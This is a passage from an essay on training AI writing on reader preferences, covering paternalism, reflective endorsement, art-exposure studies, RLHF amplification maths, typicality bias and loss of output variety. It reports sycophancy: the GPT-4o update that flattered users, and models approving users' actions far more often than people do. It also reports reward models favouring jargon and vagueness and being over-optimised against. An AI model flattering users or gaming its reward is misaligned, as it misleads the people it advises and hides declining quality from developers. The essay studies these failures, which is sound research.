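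The charge of paternalism is more practical. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can use that claim to justify ignoring what the person actually wants. A company would be doing something close to this if it trained its model against its users' choices on the theory that they would eventually be grateful.

One reply is that knowing what is good for someone doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. A model can offer the harder poem and let the reader refuse it. Besides, training on quick choices is also a decision about which of the reader's judgments should count. I think this reply only partly succeeds, because developers set a model's default style before any reader arrives, and many readers will probably never change it.

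How much paternalism is acceptable also depends on the task. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes AI agents that act as proxies, copying their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set or restrict their attitude to risk. It compares them with human agents such as lawyers, who follow professional standards whatever the client would like, and personal assistants, whose duties depend mostly on what they and the client agree. A model is more like the personal assistant when someone asks it for a bedtime poem, but more like the lawyer when someone asks it whether to leave a marriage, so in the second case its developers have more reason to hold it to a standard the user didn't choose.

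### Judging a year of reading from its end

Nobody can consult an ideal adviser, but we can ask people what they think later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging an AI system partly in this way. They argue that people's preferences come in layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values), that these change over time, and that interaction with AI helps to form them. They would therefore judge a whole course of interaction instead of each response. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement:

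$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened between the person and the system, and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is looking back, which is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The condition requires this dissatisfaction to stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$.

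The difficulty is that the system helped to produce $\theta_T$. It could pass by serving the person well, or by turning them into someone who is easily satisfied. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

At each time $t$, $d$ measures the distance between the preferences we would expect the person to have with the system ($\pi$) and with a baseline ($\pi_0$). For an educational system, the baseline might be a human tutor. The total distance must not exceed a budget $B$, and another rule limits the distance at any one time.

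The limit helps against manipulation, but it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose 40 percent of the books a reader chooses are difficult, and a year with an ordinary librarian would raise that to 45 percent. One AI system supplies easy stories until the figure is 10 percent. Another teaches patiently until it is 80 percent. In either case the reader is happy with how the year went, so both systems satisfy reflective endorsement. Both also move the reader 35 points from the 45 percent baseline. If the changes were steady, no value of $B$ would permit the second system and forbid the first.

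The reader who learned to read difficult books can presumably still enjoy an easy one, while the other reader may have lost the patience for anything hard. Kanwal and Tran want a system to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want, which might favour the teacher. But someone has to decide that these options are worth preserving, and Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework can't determine what to aim for until someone says which changes count as improvements.

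Trying to avoid that decision doesn't work well either. An earlier criterion by Micah Carroll and colleagues permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every preference the person might have. This would often rule out almost everything except inaction.

### Looking at the same paintings for seven weeks

This matters only if immediate and later judgments differ. One reason to expect later judgments of art to be more favourable but no wiser is the mere exposure effect, in which people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In a 2003 study, James Cutting briefly showed Impressionist paintings to psychology students, with the lesser-known paintings appearing four times as often as the famous ones. Afterwards, these students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen them did. If familiarity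 alone explained later judgments, a reader's considered opinion of a poem would depend mostly on how often they had seen it.

Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that tested whether a painting's quality affects how people respond to seeing it repeatedly. They used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whom critics despised, and John Everett Millais, a respected English Pre-Raphaelite. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

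Participants' liking for Millais did not change significantly, according to the Tennessee release, but the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, as saying that it rose. In both accounts, liking fell for Kinkade but not for Millais.

Meskin and his colleagues think that repeated viewing let the students see what was wrong with the Kinkades, such as garish colours and hackneyed imagery. They compare the paintings to badly made beer, whose faults may not be obvious from the first sip. If they are right, this is a problem for premise 2, because people making a quick blind choice may miss such faults.

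Cutting, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, objects that one bad artist can't represent all bad art, and that the experiment needed at least two bad artists and two good ones. He also points out that overexposure can reduce liking. The students may have tired of Kinkade's paintings because they were sweet or simple, without learning anything about their quality.

Meskin and his colleagues suggest using repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. But they also say they considered another supposedly bad painter, Armen Eloyan, for a follow-up experiment and dropped him when they began to like his paintings more. If researchers exclude the bad art that people come to like, they will almost certainly find that people come to dislike bad art.

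It is also unclear how the result applies to AI writing. Nanay observes in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that both Cutting and Meskin's group showed people the same pictures repeatedly. Someone who uses a language model every day instead sees one style across hundreds of different texts. Cutting mentions an experiment in which seeing certain Chinese characters and polygons also made people like other characters and polygons slightly more, so familiarity with a style might make people like it more. But people could also come to like AI prose less as they see more of it, as they did with Kinkade's paintings.

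### Advice that people like too much

There is more evidence about advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

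Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests looked good too. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The release finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the company had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

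OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode resembles the disagreement between general and trained readers, since many people approved of something that a few specialists found faulty. It isn't direct evidence that the users who liked the update changed their minds. OpenAI was watching their feedback over that weekend, but the company itself decided that the behaviour was unacceptable.

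In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common flattery is before testing its effects on people in controlled experiments. Across 11 models, the AI approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

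Then 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI response that either sided with them or didn't. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of conversation. The model was either flattering or not, and its flattering version approved of users about as often as commercial models do. The differences between flattering and non-flattering responses, on seven-point scales, were:

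| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses about 9 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would therefore produce more of the advice that made people less inclined to apologize.

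Cheng and colleagues took all their measurements right after participants received the advice, and didn't ask them a month later whether they were glad of it. Most people would probably prefer not to have lost a friend over a chatbot's opinion, but that is an inference, because the experiments didn't measure reflective preferences.

### Feeds, and ratings two days later

People's behaviour on social media can diverge far from what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's feed, which was ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted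 to see more like it.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the user's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left users feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, but the users in this study did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them.

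Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each user from the tweets the user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Asking people what they want can therefore introduce its own bias. Users also gave their answers right after reading a tweet, so these were stated preferences and not necessarily reflective ones.

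This is mildly reassuring for preference training. Twitter's ranking system counted lingering on a tweet as a sign of interest. A rater who compares two poems at least has to say which one is better, and that is closer to answering the survey question than to lingering.

Unlike the evidence so far, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked the same people about the same thing twice, though only eight people took part. For two weeks, a browser extension asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots on five-point scales, and to reconsider when an email on a related subject arrived later. They rated 71 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

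Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 31. The average fall was 0.38 points. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities in the main comparison (p = .045), and it wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the result wasn't significant, which suggests that a few people accounted for them.

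Participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. In an example from outside the rated conversations, another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand it, and got less food than expected. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions could reflect hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome believe they should have seen it coming.

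### How much of this applies to art

Of these studies, only the two on repeated viewing of paintings concern art, and neither involved AI. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension looked for conversations about subjects such as travel, shopping and homework, but not creative writing. So almost all the evidence that people change their minds about AI output concerns practical matters.

Later events can give people a specific reason to think worse of practical advice. They might learn that a policy it relied on has been repealed, or follow it and find that a friend is still angry. Nothing comparable happens with a poem. Readers might revise their opinion when they reread it or find the same image in six other poems, but they might just as easily never think about it again.

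Advice and poems also have different purposes. Feeling better is a side effect of good advice, and can be a bad sign if the advice was supposed to be honest, but it is a large part of what many people want from a poem. A poem that only comforts doesn't mislead anyone unless the comfort depends on a false belief about who wrote it. The fact that people like flattering advice that harms them therefore doesn't show that the easy poems they like harm them too.

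People can still rate an output highly for how it makes them feel at the time, even when they also wanted something else from it. How much this matters depends on what else they wanted. It matters a great deal when someone shows a model their own poem and asks if it is any good. That person is asking for advice, even though the subject is art, and a writer who gets only praise loses the chance to improve.

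### When reflection agrees with the first choice

Reflection might also confirm a blind preference. Nanay contrasts the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before judging it, with the critic Clement Greenberg, who was known for judging in a split second. Nanay considers both extreme, and thinks it would be surprising if first impressions and considered judgments were unrelated. Even in the study of delayed ratings, people left their accuracy ratings unchanged in 48 of 71 conversations. One participant raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject.

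If a general reader studied Eliot for a month and still preferred the AI poem, that would be a reflective preference for AI work, and anyone who defers to reflective preferences would have to accept it. It would be cheating to keep asking the reader to reflect more until they chose Eliot.

Premise 2 therefore fails as a general claim, because people prefer flattering advice that works against their own interests. For poems and stories it is partly right. A blind preference is good evidence that someone enjoyed a work on first reading, and that enjoyment has some value for them. But the preference is weak evidence of what they would choose after rereading the work, getting help with the difficult parts, or learning who wrote it. Few experiments on AI writing have measured these later choices. The interviews with writers who learned they had preferred AI prose are a poor substitute, because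 those writers had a career at stake.

A direct test would ask readers to choose between a human passage and an AI passage, both without names, and to choose again a month later. One group would only reread the passages, another would also get explanatory notes, and a third would get the notes and the authors' names. The researchers would have to account for readers who switch at random. Suppose 57 of 100 readers choose the AI passage, as general readers did on average with prompted AI text, and that each reader has a 57% chance of choosing it both times. About 25 would then switch from AI to human and about 25 from human to AI, without any reflection. Only a difference between those two numbers would count as evidence. If the AI passage kept its lead among readers who had the notes and the names, premise 2 would be much better supported for those readers than it is now.

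## How training turns a small average preference into a dominant style

Even if blind choices were a perfect guide to what is good for readers, the usual training objective could amplify the preference so much that the resulting writing no longer resembled it. This complicates premise 3, that training on a preference delivers more of what people preferred.

### From 54 percent to 96 percent

Suppose a starting model writes stories in two styles, plain and ornate, equally often. Raters prefer the plain story to the ornate one 54 percent of the time, the share SmarterX reported for the AI passages in the Times quiz. In the Bradley-Terry model, the plain style scores $\ln(0.54/0.46)$, or about 0.16, higher. This example assumes that the ratings are honest and that the reward model reproduces them exactly.

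If developers maximized the reward with no KL penalty, the ideal model would write only in the plain style. An average is highest when all the weight goes to the highest value, so even a 51 to 49 lead would be enough, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With the penalty, the exact solution to the training objective gives

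$$\frac{P(\text{plain})}{P(\text{ornate})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{plain})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{ornate})} \times \left(\frac{0.54}{0.46}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability. At β = 1 the trained model writes in the plain style 54 percent of the time, exactly in line with the raters. At β = 0.1, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power and the plain style gets 83 percent.

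A recognizable style consists of many such choices. Suppose there are ten, such as whether to open with the weather and whether to close with a lesson. Suppose also that the starting model picks each option half the time, independently of its other choices, and that raters prefer one option 54 to 46 in each case.

| | Favoured option on one choice | Favoured option on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.1% |
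| Trained, β = 1 | 54% | 0.2% |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 83% | 16% |
| Trained, β = 0.05 | 96% | 67% |

After training at β = 0.05, a combination that appeared in about one story in a thousand before training appears in two out of three, even though raters were nearly indifferent to each part of it.

Developers do use β values this small. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which studies how formatting habits spread through training, used 0.1 for DPO and began at 0.01 for reinforcement learning. But β means little by itself, because the solution depends on the reward divided by β, and reward models differ in how widely their scores vary. Training also tends to stop before it reaches the exact solution, so the percentages in the table are limits. Xiao and colleagues agree that stopping early reduces the distortion, but the target is still distorted.

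The KL penalty offers limited protection because of the direction in which it measures distance. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that the penalty discourages a model from writing what the starting model rarely wrote, but not from dropping what it often wrote. If the model in the example gave up the ornate style completely, the divergence would be only $\ln 2$, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty would subtract 0.07 points of reward, while writing only plain stories would add 0.08. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward, which favors a single outcome even though the penalty counteracts it.

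Training can reduce variety even among outputs that earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with yes-or-no rewards on tiny models that choose each symbol by looking only at the one before it. The exact solution would keep the starting model's proportions among all the outputs that earn a yes. At β = 0.02, the trained models produced valid outputs 99.6 percent of the time, but with very little variety. Their distance from the intended distribution was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, although models of the same kind could have come within 0.36. Real language models are far more flexible, so they may come closer to the exact solution.

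### Preference collapse and the matching correction

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually ignores what a minority prefers. They show that the starting model can contribute to this as well as β. Even at β = 1, the trained model multiplies the raters' preference by the starting model's probabilities, which may be lopsided.

Suppose the starting model writes in the plain style only 5 percent of the time, and raters still prefer that style 54 to 46. At β = 1, training raises its share from 5 to 5.8 percent, so readers almost always get the less preferred style. Developers would need a β of about 0.052 to raise the share to 54 percent. But if the starting model already used a style half the time and raters preferred it by the same margin, that β would raise its share to 96 percent. No single β produces a 54 percent share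 in both cases, and a model learns thousands of such choices at once.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided starting models are by generating two responses to each prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

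This finding is about pairs of individual texts, so it is weaker evidence about styles. Any particular long story is much less probable than any particular short one, but there are so many more long stories that a model can still write them most of the time.

Their correction, preference matching, aims for a model whose outputs split the way the raters did. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

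$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the model's entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many responses. To see why this works, let $\pi^*$ be the target, which gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Then $r = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all responses to the prompt. Substituting this into the objective gives

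$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log Z$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. In the two-style example, the trained model would write in the plain style 54 percent of the time, however often the starting model used it.

"All responses" includes every possible string of tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. The reward model never learned to score gibberish, so the ideal matching model produces some. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training.

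They therefore limited the variety bonus to responses that the starting model considers reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This version wrote natural text. On pairs of responses, its probabilities were closer to the reward model's preferences than those from standard training, by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. But its outputs typically had lower entropy, so a model can match preferences better on pairs and still write with less variety overall.

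It also isn't obvious that readers want matching. Suppose 54 percent of readers always prefer plain stories, 46 percent always prefer ornate ones, and each reader asks for one story from a model that can't tell which they prefer. A collapsed model, which writes only plain stories, gives 54 percent of readers their preferred style. A matching model, which writes plain stories 54 percent of the time, satisfies 54 percent of the first group and 46 percent of the second, or 50.3 percent of all readers on average.

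Matching looks better when the same reader comes back for more, because someone who prefers ornate stories gets at least some of them. It also looks better if people like variety for its own sake, which a single comparison between two stories doesn't measure.

### Typicality bias

So far the raters have had no particular leaning toward familiar text. Zhang and colleagues, in the paper on why trained models repeat themselves, argue that raters do have one, for much the same reasons that easy reading feels like good writing. They split the reward into parts:

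$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ measures how well the response does its task. The base model's log-probability, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, indicates how typical the text is, since a base model learns to predict ordinary writing. The last term depends only on the prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

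Putting this reward into the exact solution multiplies each response's probability by $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The prompt term multiplies every response equally and drops out. The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

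Among equally good responses, the last factor is constant, so training raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from rare responses to common ones, and would happen even if the reward model predicted the raters' preferences perfectly.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of assistant answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win its comparison than one the same distance below.

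In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more predictable one 51.6 to 61.7 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so these results don't reflect only human preferences.

The base model might tell three equally funny jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and after training the shares become about 97, 3 and 0.2 percent.

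This example is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a joke of $L$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$. For three 20-token jokes, the exponent is about 1.3 and the shares become roughly 55, 28 and 17 percent, so the model does not collapse onto one joke.

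A per-token bias has more effect on styles than on individual jokes. Suppose half of a model's stories are in a style that is more predictable by 0.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural-log probability). With α = 0.57, the predictable style has a reward advantage of 0.23, and raters would choose it about 56 percent of the time. After training with β = 0.1, about 91 percent of the model's stories would be in that style. So under the typicality account, a mild taste for the familiar is enough to make a style dominant when β is small, as in the earlier example.

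It is less clear whether α should be called a bias. Zhang and colleagues matched answers on correctness, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be easier to predict. Even when clarity is equal, a reader's enjoyment of familiar phrasing is real. Someone who counts that enjoyment as part of the true reward would object only to how much training magnifies it.

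### What a reward model learns from the ratings

Everything above assumes a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how far real reward models depart from those preferences on five habits of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that habit while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three general-purpose models.

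The models chose the exaggerated version more than 60 percent of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. Across the five habits, the correlation between having more of the habit and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The reward model therefore rewarded habits that people on average slightly disliked. If it had only exaggerated human taste, its correlation would have been more negative than theirs.

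Reward models matched human preferences fairly well on lists and favoured flattery about as often as people did. But on jargon and vagueness, their preferences differed from those of the human majority more than half the time.

Reward models may learn to favor jargon from a small preference in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind these reward models, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany expertise, which raters have good reason to like. A reward model can't easily separate the two, so it may learn to score jargon itself highly. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon without adding expertise, people no longer had the same reason to choose it, but the reward models still scored it highly.

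This failure differs from the two-style example, where raters got too many of the plain stories they preferred. Here, raters could prefer informed answers and get pompous ones. Story raters who choose vivid scenes might likewise get a model that overuses adjectives, though Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only answers to questions.

The problem is partly fixable. Training the reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated habit lost reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. For flattery, disagreement rose slightly, because the reward models already favoured it less than people did and the extra training widened the gap.

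Very little data can create such a habit. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with a reward model that chose the version with a list 51 percent of the time when two answers were otherwise identical. They then added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7 percent of the original training data, and the figure rose to 77.5 percent. They had first removed all the existing examples with lists, so nothing in the data contradicted the new pairs. In a real dataset, some examples would usually contradict such a preference.

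Language models trained against these reward models used more lists and bold text than before. The effect was stronger with reinforcement learning and with repeated rounds of DPO than with a single round on a fixed set of responses. A model that keeps producing new text for scoring has more chances to discover what scores well, and adding lists is easier than improving the ideas in the text.

### A judge's taste through training

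AI models do some of the rating, so a feedback loop could form. If post-training made models prefer predictable writing, and those models then rated the next generation's stories, the stories might become more predictable with each generation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) looked for the first step of this loop, in which post-training makes models prefer predictable writing.

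They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through instruction fine-tuning and DPO. At every stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured how predictable a story was by how unlikely its tokens were, on average, under another language model.

When scored by the other family's base model, the models' stories became more predictable during instruction fine-tuning, and preference training then slightly reversed the change. Compared with stories from its own base model, Zephyr's were 24.9 percent less surprising per token after instruction fine-tuning and 24.0 percent less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 percent.

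Training barely changed how the models judged which of two stories was better. No trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With ten prompts, these estimates are fairly uncertain, and the preference could have grown by as much as 5 points on the pairs that differed most, but even that is small compared with the change in the models' writing.

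This doesn't refute the typicality account, which is about the ratings that go into training. Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't test human raters or the reward models that developers use in training, so their results don't change the estimate of α. The loop looks less likely, at least for these models. A developer who replaces a base-model judge with a trained one probably isn't adding much preference for predictable stories.

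The results for the writers fit the account less well. If a lean toward typical text in the preference data were the main reason trained models write predictably, DPO should have made the stories more predictable to an outside reader, but it didn't. Zephyr is a particularly good test because it learned from the GPT-4-labelled data in which Zhang and colleagues found a lean toward typical text, yet its stories became no more predictable during DPO.

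Each family's own trained model did score the stories as more familiar after DPO than before it. Preference training may therefore have pushed each family toward a house style that looks no more ordinary to outsiders. That would fit the idea that small preferences become dominant habits better than the idea that everything drifts toward the most common phrasing.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that instruction fine-tuning could increase or reduce the variety of a model's output, depending on the model and the data. The example answers developers choose for a model to imitate may therefore matter as much as the ratings they collect afterwards. I think typicality bias in the ratings is real, but nobody has yet established how much it contributes to the final style.

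Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried and failed to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They produced the less predictable stories by raising the randomness of the model's word choices, or by choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the less predictable stories were badly broken, including one in which a clock changed from a neon display to a metal ball, and they preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Eight pairs and two readers are weak evidence, but the result suggests that some of what α measures is a reasonable preference for stories that make sense.

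Every trained judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order when asked which was better, but none could when asked which was more creative. After instruction fine-tuning, Zephyr's judge chose the scrambled words as more creative 87 percent of the time. A developer who used that judge to reward creativity would get text much worse than predictable prose.

### Optimizing too hard

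The more thoroughly a model searches for high scores, the more it benefits from the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The winning draft will probably be good, but the error will probably have raised its score too. Its score will be about 3.5 above average, with only half of that coming from quality. Its quality will therefore be about 1.8 above average, while a judge that made no errors would have picked a draft about 2.5 above.

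In that example, more searching still improves quality, but by less than it raises the scores. The problem is worse when the reward model makes larger errors on unusual text than on ordinary text. The reward model learned from comparisons between ordinary drafts, and optimization moves the trained model's writing away from drafts like those. Eventually the highest scores go to text that the reward model badly misjudges, and true quality falls while the scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimization.

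Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality would have required human judgments at every step, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

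More ratings help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that the best of up to 8,192 drafts could reach. That score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only about three quarters as much as the first. A plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but linear growth fits very poorly.

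The researchers could see the peak in these experiments because they had a gold model's scores. A developer who relies on human readers has no such score and must keep collecting fresh judgments to notice when quality starts to fall. Those judgments must also come from people who would notice the decline, because general readers who see one story each may not object to a habit that becomes obvious only across fifty stories.

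A large β limits over-optimization by keeping the model close to where it started, but it also preserves the starting model's habits, including those that readers disliked. A small β lets training overcome those habits, but it also magnifies slight preferences and exposes more of the reward model's errors. Better ratings would reduce the errors but wouldn't stop the magnification, which happens even when the ratings are sound and the reward model is perfect.

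Premise 3 is therefore usually right about which style readers prefer, as long as raters were responding to the quality that the reward model learned to reward, but it is unreliable about how much of that style they want. Readers who split 54 to 46 can end up with a model that writes one way 96 percent of the time, though no rater expressed a preference for that. The difference hardly matters to a reader who wants one story, but it matters more to someone who asks for twenty and to an audience of millions who all ask the same model.

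## Loss of variety in model output, and what restores it

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models by different developers, using bare requests such as "Write a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of eleven words, including "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the stories as in novels published between 2007 and 2021.

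Model output can lose variety in three ways. One model may give nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a request. Different models may give the same answer, so switching to another company's chatbot doesn't help. Texts written for different requests or in different genres may also share a style or a way of building a plot.

### How to measure variety

Counting different words is a simple way to measure variety, but it can mislead. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gives the example of 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for a short story by Franz Kafka. A word count can show that "bakery" keeps appearing, but not that the same plot turn keeps appearing in different words. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. In one line of these models, the score for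 variety of wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the finished one, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Scores for meaning usually rely on embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Researchers average it over all pairs of answers.

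The alternative is to label the main idea of each answer and count. If idea $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the answers, then

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad N = \frac{1}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the chance that two answers picked at random share an idea, and $N$ is the effective number of ideas. In the earlier example, a base model told three jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, which gives $C = 0.38$ and $N = 2.6$. With shares of 97, 3 and 0.2 percent, the model can still produce all three jokes, but $N$ falls to 1.06, which is effectively one joke.

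Neither number means much without a comparison. Two metaphors for time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. The useful comparisons are with answers that express different ideas on the same subject, and with the answers people would give.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. They took 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. In the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. In the paper's main example, a request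 for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 models, most of them newer, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They had an AI model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent, followed by a long tail that included trains, glaciers and candles. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. In responses from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The answers therefore form one dominant idea with a long tail, rather than the two clusters the original paper described.

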